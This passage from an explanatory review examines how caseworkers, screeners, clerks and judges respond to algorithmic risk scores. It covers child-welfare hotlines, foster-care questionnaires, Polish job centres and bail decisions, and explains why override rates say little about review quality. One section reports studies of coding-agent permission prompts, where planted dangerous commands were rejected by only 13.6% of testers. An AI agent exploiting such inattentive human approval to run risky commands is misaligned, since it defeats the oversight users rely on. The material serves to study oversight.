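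The comparison of 66% with 57% is between wrongly flagged cases and all flagged ones, most of which were high-risk. In the later paper, Fogliato and colleagues instead compared wrongly flagged referrals with unflagged ones that had similar correct scores, allegations and screeners. The wrong flag more than doubled the odds of an investigation, and caseworkers were then less likely to find that these families needed services. So screeners may have resisted wrong flags more than right ones but still had some families investigated because of them. However, with only 41 wrongly flagged referrals, the result didn't meet the researchers' own standard for statistical significance.

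The fault also didn't affect referrals at random. Fogliato and colleagues could partly predict the size of the error from a referral's characteristics, so referrals with wrong scores differed from the others in ways that might have affected the decision regardless of the score. The evidence that screeners avoided errors of omission when scores were too low is fairly strong. There is much weaker evidence that they avoided errors of commission, which are the main danger when a reviewer receives a recommendation to act.

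Screeners in Allegheny were well placed to catch errors because they could check the original records, and many had learned the job before the tool existed. The housing office's caseworkers would be less able to catch errors if they saw only a summary that the software had compiled from the same faulty data.

### Experienced and newer screeners

If screeners resisted bad scores because they had worked without the tool, that resistance should fade as they retire. Cheng and Chouldechova looked for signs of this in 28,736 referrals from December 2016 to December 2019. They classed 11 screeners as senior, each of whom had handled at least 300 referrals both before and after the tool arrived. Another 16 had started after it arrived and handled at least 300. The remaining 49 were mostly temporary staff.

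Senior screeners investigated more often than newer ones at every score. Adjusted for supervisor, month and referral details, the difference was about 10 percentage points at a score of 1 and 4 points at a score of 20. The gap narrowed because newer screeners followed the score slightly more closely. Each additional point raised the probability of an investigation by 1.1 percentage points for newer screeners and 0.8 for senior ones.

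But newer screeners compensated for the fault just as well. When the displayed score was too low, the probability of an investigation was 14 percentage points higher for senior screeners and 15 points higher for newer ones than when the same displayed score was correct. For mandatory referrals, Cheng and Chouldechova found no clear evidence that supervisors' decisions depended on the screener's experience.

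This evidence is reassuring about the first few years, but the data on wrong scores end in July 2018. The newer screeners still worked alongside senior colleagues, who may have taught them to check the records. Screeners might behave differently at a hotline where nobody has ever worked without a score.

The study also can't show which group made better decisions. Senior screeners may recognise dangers that the score doesn't reflect, or they may investigate too readily. Supervisors told the researchers that they sometimes give complex cases to experienced staff, which could explain part of the gap if the data don't record that complexity.

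### The dispute over racial disparity

Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, estimated that Allegheny's tool, deciding alone, would have screened in Black children at a rate 20 percentage points higher than white children. With workers making the decisions, the gap was 9 points.

Fogliato and colleagues made a similar comparison but also included the period before the county adopted the tool. To estimate the results of using the tool alone, they assumed that the county would investigate the highest-scoring referrals until it reached the same total number of investigations.

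| Who decided | Referrals with a Black child | Other referrals | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 68% | 59% | 9 points |
| Workers with the tool | 62% | 53% | 9 points |
| Tool alone (simulated) | 66% | 51% | 15 points |

Workers' discretion therefore made the racial gap smaller than the tool alone would have, though the gap did not change when the tool was introduced. Fogliato and colleagues found no sign that workers responded to the score differently depending on a child's race. The gap was smaller than it would have been under the tool alone because workers also relied on other information.

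There are two objections to using the simulated tool as the benchmark. The simulation lets the tool decide alone, which the county never proposed. Fogliato and colleagues also based the simulation on the faulty scores. According to Cheng and Chouldechova, the fault inflated scores more often for white children than for Black children, so a tool with correct data might have had an even larger gap.

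A smaller gap also doesn't prove better judgment. If the county followed the tool for half of its referrals and drew lots for the rest, the 15-point gap would fall to 7.5 points, but many decisions would be arbitrary. To know whether workers improved on the tool, researchers would need to check whether children were safe in the cases where workers departed from its recommendation.

The other benchmark is what workers did before they had the tool. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2023) compared the change in the racial gap for referrals that the tool scored with the change for referrals it didn't affect. A wider trend should have narrowed the gap in both groups. According to the department, they estimated that the tool cut the gap in investigations of the highest-risk referrals from 10.6 points to 1.8, and the gap in removals from home among investigated children from 4.3 points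 to 1.2.

This design is stronger than a plain before-and-after comparison, but it assumes that the two kinds of referral would otherwise have followed the same trend. Two of the three researchers also helped to build the tool. The team had later data than Fogliato and colleagues, whose study ended in 2017. The county had since repaired the fault and revised the model, which may explain why only one team found a reduction.

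The department lists Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince's evaluation as further support and gives its results as a 32% reduction in the investigation gap and a 100% reduction in the removal gap. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince report more cautiously that racial differences generally narrowed but did not disappear, and that some differences in outcomes over the following six months widened.

Workers and the tool can each reduce the other's disparity. If both rely partly on information that works against Black families, but not the same information, combining them can produce a smaller gap than either would alone. The evidence that workers reduce the tool's disparity comes from a simulation, and the evidence that the tool reduces theirs depends on the period and the comparison group. Neither shows how large the gap would be if every decision were correct.

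### Trials of hotline scores

Randomised trials avoid many of these problems because chance decides which cases come with a score. Grimon and Mills ran one in Larimer County, Colorado (*Better Together?*, 2025). *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) reports that introducing the tool made the agency's interventions more accurate and reduced both hospital-reported injuries and racial and socio-economic disparities in interventions. The department reports that the racial gap in screen-in rates fell by 50% and the gap in hospital stays for injuries by 56%.

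The injury result is the best evidence that giving hotline staff a score can make children safer, because hospitals record injuries whether or not the agency investigated the family. The trial compared staff who had the score with staff who didn't, so it supports using the score as advice. It doesn't show whether the agency could let software decide the clearest cases.

Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman (2025) tested a similar tool in Douglas County, also in Colorado. According to the department, earlier results from this research showed that staff relied less on the algorithm when they had better information from other sources. The tool also reduced the processing time for each referral by about 5%, or a minute and a half on a half-hour referral. The Swedish breast cancer trial saved far more by removing a reader from most cases.

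Haim and Vaithianathan studied a large county in the western United States, where teams of a supervisor and up to three caseworkers discuss up to four referrals an hour. The county introduced a score in December 2021, but its case management system could display it only in morning sessions. The researchers used this limitation as a natural experiment, with afternoon teams as the comparison group. Their data cover about 130,000 records from October 2020 to September 2023, one for each child in each referral.

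The tool had modest effects. Teams with access to it screened in fewer low-risk referrals and sent more of the others to an informal assessment instead of a formal investigation. Teams that used the score were about 9 percentage points less likely to screen in a low-risk referral, after adjustment for the supervisor, the date and the details of the referral. But teams chose whether to use the score, and did so for only 36% of the records after the launch. The screen-in rate for the lowest-risk referrals was 3.7 points lower when the score was available, whether or not teams used it, but this difference could be due to chance.

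The effects were concentrated in the first months and then faded, even though teams consulted the score more often over time. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that screeners either learned from the score or learned to disregard it. The model may also have become less accurate as conditions changed after the pandemic. The agency would keep most of the benefit if screeners had learned from the score, but would lose it if they had stopped heeding it. The study doesn't show which explanation is correct.

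After the launch, morning teams screened in 48% of cases and afternoon teams 37%, although the average risk score was the same. The tool was supposed to reduce screening in, so the sessions evidently differed in more than access to it, which is a serious weakness in the design. Researchers would normally check whether the same difference existed before the launch, but Haim and Vaithianathan could not tell morning and afternoon sessions apart in that period because the timestamps were unreliable. They acknowledge that this ruled out a simple comparison of the change in each. Their results are therefore weaker evidence than those of a randomised trial.

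They also tested whether the display itself influenced decisions. The dashboard changed colour at fixed points on the risk scale, so two referrals with nearly identical risk could appear in different colours. Most boundaries made no difference, but teams were more likely to screen in referrals and to order a formal investigation where orange became red. A designer who chooses where the display turns red may be setting a default without intending to.

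### Outcomes that nobody sees

Researchers in all of these studies need a measure of a good decision, but the hotline's decisions determine much of what they can observe. When staff screen in a referral, a caseworker visits and may find that the family needs services. When staff screen it out, the records contain nothing more about the family unless someone reports them again. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

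Suppose a hotline investigates 450 referrals and finds that 90 of the families, or 20%, need services. If it had closed the 100 least serious-looking of those referrals without investigating, and 6 of those families needed services, it would have found 84 families in need among 350 investigations, or 24%. Its decisions would look more accurate, but six families would have gone without help and been missing from the figures.

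The share of investigated referrals accepted for services can also change for reasons unrelated to screening. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that it rose from 18% to 21% after the launch, and took this as a sign of better decisions. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince found that the probability of acceptance later fell by 8 percentage points. It also fell for allegations that the county must investigate regardless of the score, so at least part of the drop probably came from changes in policy or practice.

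Hotline records show a new report about the same child even if staff closed the first one. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince found that the risk of another report within 180 days of a screen-out was 1.4 points lower with the later version of the tool than before the county had any tool. The probability that a child would return in a report that staff screened in and accepted for services fell by 2.7 points. This is some evidence that the county was not closing dangerous cases more often. But new reports depend on whether a teacher or neighbour notices something and calls, and the pandemic probably affected that.

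Results can conflict even within one study. In Haim and Vaithianathan's largest sample, children were 3.2 percentage points less likely to be reported to the hotline again within two years if the team had used the tool. In a smaller sample from after the launch, 56% of children were reported again when the team had used it and 51% when it hadn't. Neither comparison adjusts for differences between the children.

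The tools predict removal from home, which is a more serious outcome. Removal also depends on what the agency does, because it usually follows an investigation. An investigation may lead to a removal that would not otherwise have happened, or to help that makes one unnecessary. Haim and Vaithianathan report that decisions based on their county's score would have predicted removals better than the staff's decisions did. This comparison favours the tool because it was built to predict removals, while staff have to judge whether the current allegation meets the legal standard for an investigation. The tool is designed not to use that allegation.

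Hospital records avoid much of this circularity, which is why the Larimer County result is such important evidence. But these records omit neglect that never leads to an injury, and a needless investigation can distress a family without appearing in them. An agency that wants to reduce unnecessary investigations could therefore judge the same tool differently from one that wants to prevent injuries.

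Nobody can calculate how the accuracy of staff at these hotlines compares with the model's, because that would require knowing how often each was right about the same referrals, including the ones that staff closed. Cheng and Chouldechova decline to judge the quality of screeners' decisions because they have no good record of which children were maltreated. An agency could fill part of the gap by investigating a small random sample of the referrals it would normally close, but it would have to send caseworkers to families it had no other reason to visit.

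## Transcripts and interviews with caseworkers

Hotline records show what staff decided, but not what they thought of the score. To find out, researchers have recorded meetings and interviewed caseworkers. Many of these researchers start from the work of the American political scientist Michael Lipsky, whose book *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) describes how social workers, police officers and teachers cope with more cases than they have time for.

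These officials can't give every client the attention that the rules assume, so they take shortcuts. *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow's study of social workers and algorithmic tools, summarises Lipsky's list of shortcuts as intuition, simplification and routine. Lipsky argued that such officials in effect make policy, because their shortcuts determine what the public receives. The housing office may promise a full review to every applicant in its deferral band, but if caseworkers phone employers only about files that look promising, the other applicants get a shorter review.

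A score offers busy officials another shortcut. It can also get in their way, if it leads to decisions they think are wrong.

### Recorded meetings in Douglas County

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of 41 meetings from the Douglas County trial described earlier. Teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports of suspected abuse or neglect and decided which to investigate. Only some of the reports went to teams that could see a risk score.

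The score ranked children from 1 to 20 by their risk of removal from home, as Allegheny's did. The software used 460 predictors from child protection and public benefits records, but nothing from the current report. Teams read the family's history and the report, discussed the case, and reached a provisional decision before they opened the score. The whole process took about 12 minutes for an average report.

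When the score agreed with the team's decision, someone would say that it made sense, and the team would move on. Eiermann and colleagues found no instance of anyone questioning a score that agreed with the team.

Scores in the middle of the scale frustrated the teams. One team couldn't decide whether the evidence justified an investigation. They opened the score and found an 8, which a caseworker said roughly matched how they felt. Another caseworker called a 12 a "very neutral number", and a third called such scores useless.

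When the score differed from their own judgment, teams usually looked for reasons it was wrong instead of reconsidering. They thought the software gave too much weight to old history or to particular facts, such as a parent's drinking, or that it lacked context. One team closed a report with a score of 19 because the agency had already investigated the concerns behind it.

Some of these explanations were sound. For example, the software couldn't account for a child's recent injury because it didn't use the report. Others were mistaken. One caseworker attributed a low score to a history that contained only a drink-driving charge, but the software didn't use parents' criminal records. The teams could see those records and tended to forget that the score didn't include them.

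Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that changed because of a high score. In one, a team had decided to close a report of physical abuse that lacked crucial details. After seeing a score of 16, a caseworker urged the others to reconsider because nobody could rule out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts. In the other, a team had closed a report of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. After seeing a score of 20, the team alerted the colleagues handling that case. The researchers describe no case in which a low score persuaded a team to drop an investigation.

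In Agudo and colleagues' experiment, many people who had judged first still abandoned a correct answer when they saw wrong advice, while the Douglas County teams kept their decisions. A group that has just reached a decision through debate may be less likely to change it than a person working alone.

Eiermann and colleagues also found that scores did not predict decisions (β = −0.02, p = 0.72, where β is the change in the log-odds of an investigation for each additional point). They take this as confirmation that the score seldom changed anyone's mind, but it is weak confirmation. If the score reflected the same dangers that teams noticed, even teams that ignored it should have investigated high-scoring families more often, as Allegheny's screeners did before they had a tool. The lack of association therefore suggests that teams and the software ranked families differently. One reason may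 be that families with long histories tend to have high scores but may already have an open case, which is a reason to close a new report.

The estimate is also imprecise. Given its standard error of 0.04, a ten-point higher score could be associated with anything from about 60% lower odds of an investigation to about 80% higher odds.

### What a middling score means

The teams read the scale as if 1 meant "close the report", 20 meant "investigate", and scores in between meant uncertainty. But the scale only ranks children by their chance of removal. Those who scored below 9 had less than a 5% chance, and even those who scored 20 had a 35% chance. An 8 was therefore a fairly confident prediction that the child would stay at home. The screen showed these percentages, but the teams discussed only the score.

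The percentages help only if someone decides what chance of removal justifies an investigation. At a threshold of 20%, a score of 8 is a clear reason to close the report, while at a threshold of 4% the decision may be close. Eiermann and colleagues never heard a team discuss such a threshold.

Staff who set a middling score aside rely only on their own judgment. A deferral band is meant to make them do this, but it also means they can't use the model to catch their own errors on these cases. In Douglas County, colleagues took part in every discussion and a supervisor could overturn the result. A housing office caseworker who works alone may have neither safeguard. Ambiguous files also leave the most room for the stereotyping that some of the experiments on advice found. Eiermann and colleagues did not compare decisions with what later happened to the children, so nobody knows how good the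 teams' judgment was on these reports.

The teams also knew that researchers were filming them. Eiermann and colleagues doubt that the teams censored themselves, since members chatted freely about their personal interests. Still, a camera could make people more careful to give their own reasons and less willing to follow the score. Transcripts also don't show when someone silently changed their mind. The trial accounts for such changes by comparing teams with and without the score, and it also found modest effects. The recordings come from one county soon after it introduced the tool. The county has since updated it, so staff may treat the score differently now.

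For *A Case Study of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Agencies*, Farley, Loper and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 caseworkers, supervisors and leaders at two county agencies. Supervisors opened the tool's prediction in a team meeting, and the group's decision could differ from it. Supervisors in particular valued the tool as extra information, but staff complained that its predictions did not fit the allegation or the legal standard.

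### Changing the answers

Douglas County's teams could overrule the score, so they had no need to manipulate it. Manipulating it would also have been hard, because the software took its data from government databases. Many other tools are questionnaires that a caseworker fills in. If the result is binding, changing an answer may be the caseworker's only way to get a different decision.

Emily Bosk and Megan Feely compared two US states that used the same questionnaire to sort families by risk. According to UConn Today's *Too Hot or Too Cold?*, a university news report on the study, one state's legislature had made the questionnaire compulsory, and its result replaced professional judgment. Some workers there raised or lowered scores to get the outcome they thought was right. In the other state, workers completed the questionnaire but mostly relied on their own judgment and on discussions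 with supervisors.

This suggests that staff bend rules informally when they lack formal discretion, although the two states may have differed in other relevant ways. The questionnaire's developers intended staff to combine the score with judgment but had never explained how, and staff in neither state did so.

Saxena and Guha (2023), in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, give a closer view of how staff change answers. Over two years, Saxena observed 80 meetings at a child-welfare agency in Wisconsin and interviewed 20 of its staff. They had to use a questionnaire called CANS (Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths), which rates foster children on 104 items. Its designers wanted to help professionals discuss a child's needs and plan care. An algorithm now also uses the answers to recommend mental health services and a type of foster home, and to set the foster parents' pay. Staff described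 several reasons for changing them:

- **Foreseeable needs.** One child became severely depressed every year around the holidays, and a foster parent had to quit work to provide care. CANS covers only the past 30 days, so staff raised the scores in advance.
- **Keeping a placement.** Good foster homes are scarce and the basic pay is low. Staff exaggerated children's needs so that foster parents could afford to keep them.
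- **Pressure from foster parents.** A supervisor described foster parents who had received $1,500 for one child and demanded the same for the next, whatever that child's needs.
- **Lack of places.** The algorithm sometimes recommended a residential centre that had no room. Staff then changed the scores to fit a group home or foster home that was less able to care for the child.

The payment rule encourages high scores. Staff repeat the assessment every six months, and foster parents' pay falls as a child's behaviour improves, so they lose money by helping the child. New caseworkers learned from experienced colleagues how to raise scores without attracting attention.

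Saxena and Guha don't estimate how often staff changed answers. They relied partly on what people remembered and chose to tell them, and a caseworker is more likely to volunteer a story about helping a depressed child than one about doing a favour for a friend.

### Shaping the interview in Polish job centres

Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people from 2014 to 2019. Staff had an official way to change its results but seldom used it. *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, describes how the software assigned each person to one of three "profiles" based on 24 questions. It took eight answers from existing records, and a clerk entered the other 16 during an interview. About a third of unemployed people ended up in the third profile, which excluded them from most training and employment programmes. They had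 no right of appeal. To change a profile, clerks had to type a justification, and the software warned them that it recorded every change.

In the first months, clerks changed only 0.58% of profiles. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* ("Are the algorithms misleading?"), add that more than half the clerks never changed one. But these figures don't include the influence clerks had already had during the interview.

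Clerks asked open questions and then picked the closest answer from a fixed list, which the ministry advised them not to show to the unemployed person. The list for the question about obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness or a criminal record. Some clerks recorded a homeless person's obstacle as "too much competition" or poor job-search skills. Others asked about further problems until they found one on the list, such as poor health. Some made sure homeless people ended up in the third profile, whatever the algorithm's result.

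Clerks also had to decide whether to count someone as willing to commute three hours a day if that person would do it only for good pay. They skipped some questions because they thought they already knew the answers. In a 2019 survey of staff at 190 job centres, 82% said they rephrased questions in at least half of their interviews. The workload left them little time to be careful. In 2014 there were 234 unemployed people for each of these clerks, and that December the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds per question.

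Most of this is not rule-bending. A clerk who has to record homelessness on a list that doesn't include it has no right answer to choose. Putting every homeless person in the third profile is much closer to rule-bending, because the clerk chooses the result first and disregards the algorithm.

In the same survey, 58% of staff said they usually or always corrected a result that seemed wrong, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.58% of profiles changed in 2014. Corrections probably became more common over time, and staff may also have overstated how often they made them. Clerks who steer the answers may also seldom get a result that seems wrong to them. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, found that staff criticised the algorithm and worked around it, but were reluctant to correct it openly. A low override rate can therefore result from quiet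 resistance as well as from too much trust.

| System | Who supplies the answers | Can staff openly depart from the result? | What staff did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Douglas County | Government databases | Yes | Explained away scores they disagreed with |
| Bosk and Feely's strict state | Caseworkers | No | Some changed scores |
| Bosk and Feely's loose state | Caseworkers | Yes | Mostly relied on their own judgment |
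| CANS in Wisconsin | Caseworkers, with information from foster parents | Staff said they had to follow it | Changed scores |
| Polish job centres | Databases and clerks | Yes, with a recorded justification | Seldom changed a profile, but shaped the interview |

### When rule-bending corrects a bad rule

Raising the scores of the child who becomes depressed every winter seems justified. The caseworkers knew a specific fact that a colleague could check, and the tool missed it because of its 30-day window. The extra money also covered a real cost of looking after the child. Raising scores because a foster parent insists on $1,500 has none of these merits, and it gives more public money to foster parents who bargain harder.

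Changing scores to fit the available places is harder to judge. If no residential centre has room, the child still has to live somewhere, and a false score gets a group home placement approved. But the file then understates the child's needs. Officials who plan services from such files will underestimate the need for residential places, which makes the shortage harder to fix.

Workers who bend a rule may also be wrong. States introduced risk questionnaires partly because different workers reached different conclusions from the same facts. A worker who lowers a score to match their own impression brings that problem back, and nobody reviews the impression. The Polish clerks who put homeless people in the third profile cut them off from most programmes because of their own view of who could benefit.

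Even well-meant changes treat people unequally. If one housing office caseworker leaves babysitting money out of a family's income, that family gets the subsidy, while a family with the same income and a stricter caseworker does not. Such changes also help keep the income rule in place, because managers see few complaints from the families it would have hurt most.

One way to tell a correction from a favour is to ask whether the worker would put the reason in writing. An official override requires a written reason, which a supervisor can then accept or reject. If staff have no override they feel free to use, they make both kinds of change in secret, and the two look the same in the data.

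### How altered answers distort the band

*How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* compares caseworkers' notes with their answers to a risk questionnaire in 2,000 cases from Washington state. In 31.5% of the cases where the notes described an unsafe home, the questionnaire recorded no such risk, although the same caseworker had completed both. Caseworkers may have written the notes at a different time or meant something different by risk, so the mismatches are not evidence of manipulation. If ordinary casework produces this many mismatches, an auditor who finds one has only weak evidence that someone altered an answer.

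Undetected changes to files can mislead an organisation about where its deferral band should end. Suppose 50 applicants to the housing office correctly score about 0.72. The software approves them all, and 14 turn out to be ineligible, as the score predicts. Caseworkers then raise 25 other files from 0.28 to 0.72 by leaving out some income. If the caseworkers chose these families out of sympathy, and not because they knew more about the families' eligibility, about 18 of the 25 are ineligible. An audit of the 75 approvals would find 32 errors, an error rate of 43% instead of the 28% predicted by the scores.

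The office would conclude that the model is unreliable at 0.72 and raise the upper edge of the band. Applicants who reported their income honestly would then wait for a review, although the model was right about them. If the office never audits approvals and retrains the model on its own past decisions, the 25 altered files instead become examples of correct approvals.

The Polish ministry drew conclusions from similarly incomplete data. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues studied internal documents, some of which a digital rights group had won in court, and found that the ministry took the small number of corrections as evidence that the algorithm worked, even though its developers knew that staff avoided making them. Earlier corrections were also one reason for changing how the algorithm set the boundaries between profiles. But the corrections left out anything clerks had done during interviews,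 so they were a poor guide to where staff disagreed with the algorithm. The ministry later tried to encourage corrections by adding a list of standard justifications, which made it less work to disagree openly.

### How often staff defer to the tool

Snow interviewed 13 practitioners in children's services at four sites in Britain and the United States. Nine combined the tool's output with their own judgment, which Snow calls "artificing". Five ignored the tool, and one deferred to it. Some people fell into more than one group, so the numbers add up to more than 13.

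The practitioner who deferred was responding to an invented case, in which the tool raised five warning flags about a child who had not worried the practitioner. The practitioner would have investigated immediately. Snow suspects the motive was caution more than trust in the tool, because nobody described closing a case against their own judgment over a low score. In Douglas County, too, both changed decisions were towards doing more.

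Blending may be less common in practice than these numbers suggest. Five of the 13 were not yet using the tool in their work, so their answers were hypothetical. Snow also counted people as blending if they were willing to reconsider a decision, and willingness is easier to express in an interview than to act on. One practitioner in this group said that a score of 20 on a case they had decided to close would make them look at it again, but might not change their mind.

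Combining a tool with human judgment also brings in the flaws of that judgment. Seven of the nine caseworkers who did this showed signs of bias in response to Snow's invented cases. Several would have treated a low-risk child more cautiously because a similar case had gone wrong the week before. Those who ignored the tool often misunderstood it, and some believed it couldn't use case notes when it did.

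The Polish research found more deference. ITA's *Human in the Loop* (2025), a notice for a talk by Sztandar-Sztanderska in Vienna, refers to evidence that job-centre staff relied too heavily on the algorithm. *How Context Matters*, an article on the same algorithm, attributes the quality of staff oversight to policy, organisation, professionalism and technology, as well as to the limits of human attention. Snow's practitioners could disagree with their tools without justifying it to a computer, and some described talking to the family before deciding. The Polish staff had about five minutes per person and left a record whenever they changed a result. The same caseworkers might therefore defer to the software in one office but not in another, depending on how much time they have and how much trouble it is to disagree.

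## Override rates, time pressure and rubber-stamping in deployed systems

Most organisations that have people review a machine's recommendations can look up how often the reviewers override them. The Polish ministry took its low rate of corrections as a sign that the algorithm worked, but it could also have meant that clerks weren't checking. The correction rate can't show which explanation is right, because it depends on both how good the recommendations are and how carefully people review them.

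### What a 95% approval rate can hide

Suppose the housing office changes its procedure so that the software recommends a decision on every file and a manager approves or overrides it. The manager approves 950 of 1,000 recommendations. At least three kinds of manager could produce that figure:

| Manager | Errors among the recommendations | Errors corrected | Right recommendations overturned | Errors left |
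|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, with a good model | 50 | 45 | 5 | 10 |
| Careless, with a good model | 50 | 5 | 45 | 90 |
| Careless, with borderline files only | 400 | 32 | 18 | 386 |

The careful manager removes most of the model's errors, while the careless manager, using the same model, nearly doubles them. The manager who reviews borderline files, on which the model is right 60% of the time, leaves almost all of the model's errors uncorrected.

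All three managers override 5% of recommendations, because

override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × f

where e is the model's error rate, c is the share of its errors that the manager catches, and f is the share of right recommendations that the manager wrongly overturns. For the borderline files, that is 0.40 × 0.08 + 0.60 × 0.03 = 0.05. An office that knows only the override rate can't work out the other three numbers.

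An override rate is slightly more informative when the model's error rate is known. If the model is wrong on 400 files and the manager overrides 50, at least 350 errors remain. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on using AI to write and test software, recommends this comparison and points out that someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors isn't reviewing. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) notes that a high override rate doesn't prove good review either, because the overrides may be wrong.

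### Four better tests

The most direct test is for the office to plant files with known errors in the manager's queue and count how many the manager catches. It should also plant files that look odd but are right, because a manager who rejects everything would catch every error. The test needs a fair number of files, because if a manager catches 15 of 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 91%. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones.

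Time per case is easier to measure. A manager who spends 15 seconds on files that take two minutes to read can't be reading them. A long time is much weaker evidence that the manager read the file, since it may have been left open while the manager did something else. A short time can be reasonable for easy cases, such as the mammograms that the German screening software tagged "normal".

The office can also follow up the cases in which the manager overrode the software. If the manager approved 50 applicants whom the software would have refused, an audit can show how many were eligible. But some decisions prevent anyone from learning whether they were right, as when hotline staff close a report and nobody visits the family.

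In a blind second review, another caseworker decides a random sample of the files without seeing the model's recommendation or the first decision. By the earlier estimate, caseworkers working blind should disagree with the model on about 45% of borderline files. If a manager who sees the recommendation disagrees with it on only 5%, the manager is accepting many recommendations they would have rejected if working blind. The test is expensive, and it measures how much the recommendation influences people but not whether that influence is good. Two careful people will disagree on some hard files, so a single disagreement doesn't show that either was careless.

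### Permission prompts for coding agents

A coding agent is an AI system that writes software and runs commands on a developer's computer. Many agents ask for permission before they run a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of these requests. Giri and Raina (2026), in *Introducing "Approve for me" in Kiro*, report a rate of 97.1% for one week's use of Amazon's agent.

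Most commands are harmless, so a careful developer would also approve nearly all of them. The approval rate also excludes sessions where people had turned off approval prompts. A quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions start in a mode that skips these prompts, and 13.4% of Kiro's sessions started with a similar setting.

To test whether people would reject a dangerous command, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers. They knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. An automatic check, in which another model reviews each command, blocked 89% of the same commands.

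The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most developers. Anthropic also published the results to explain why it was making the automatic check the default. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how many harmless ones the check would have blocked. Still, a catch rate of 13.6% is far too low to count as effective review.

Testers also caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the automatic check missed (5%), compared with 137 of the 937 that it blocked (15%). The numbers are small, but testers and the check seem to have tended to miss the same commands. Having a person review whatever the check approved would have raised the combined catch rate by less than one percentage point.

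The catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Repetition probably made people less attentive, though testers who clicked through quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 prompts.

Developers don't approve everything this readily. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for whole tasks. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026) found a similar contrast in a survey of 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did so more often than the others, so knowing about the risk was evidently not enough to prevent it. These results are self-reported, but they suggest that the same person can review one thing carefully and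 rubber-stamp another.

One reason may be that the prompts give people little to review. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) notes that a prompt shows the command but not its effect on the user's files. A request to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it lets the script run whatever code it contains. Reading the prompt more carefully would not help the developer, because the prompt leaves out what the script will do. Of the 290 problem reports the paper analyses, 80 involved users who had switched to automatic approval and 31 involved prompts that were hard to interpret.

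### How developers change with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) followed how people's use of Claude Code changes. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, they did so in more than 40%. Over the same range of experience, the share of turns in which they interrupted the agent rose from 5% to about 9%. (A turn is the stretch of work between one instruction and the agent's next stop.)

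Anthropic interprets this as experienced users moving from approving each step to watching for trouble. In Baum and Laux's terms, they turn from gates into switches. This may well be a better use of their attention, but the logs don't show that it is safer. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction, and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Interrupting also comes too late for a command that has already deleted something, though Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions its models take through its general programming interface are irreversible.

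Another weakness of the comparison is that people who reach 750 sessions have chosen to keep using the agent, so they may have trusted it more from the start.

### Bail judges who overrule an algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases before 62 bail judges in a large American city from October 2016 to March 2020. An algorithm estimated each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again before trial, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall, so they were not rubber-stamping them.

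To learn whether the overrides improved decisions, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. A judge may override the algorithm because they think the court should release more people in general, or because they disagree about which defendants are risky. Matching the release rates isolates the second reason, which is the only one that tests the judge's skill at predicting risk.

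For example, suppose a judge releases 830 of 1,000 defendants, and 150 of those released miss court or are arrested again. The algorithm would release the 830 with the lowest risk scores. If 130 of that group would have missed court or been arrested again, the judge's choices led to 20 more cases of misconduct, a rate 2.4 percentage points higher among released defendants.

The judge detained some of the algorithm's 830, so nobody knows what they would have done if released. To estimate this, the researchers relied on the court assigning cases to judges almost at random, which gives each judge a similar mix of defendants. Among defendants with scores below some cut-off, one judge might release 90%, of whom 14% offend or miss court, and another might release 95%, of whom 15% do. Extending this trend to a judge who releases everyone gives an estimate of 16% for the whole group. The researchers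 repeated this for many cut-offs.

"Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion", a study of bail decisions, found that judges' discretion raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, a 15% increase. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen at random whom to release. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm.

The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so a court could not have told the two groups apart by monitoring override rates. The groups differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the worse judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges were also much more likely to have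 worked in law enforcement.

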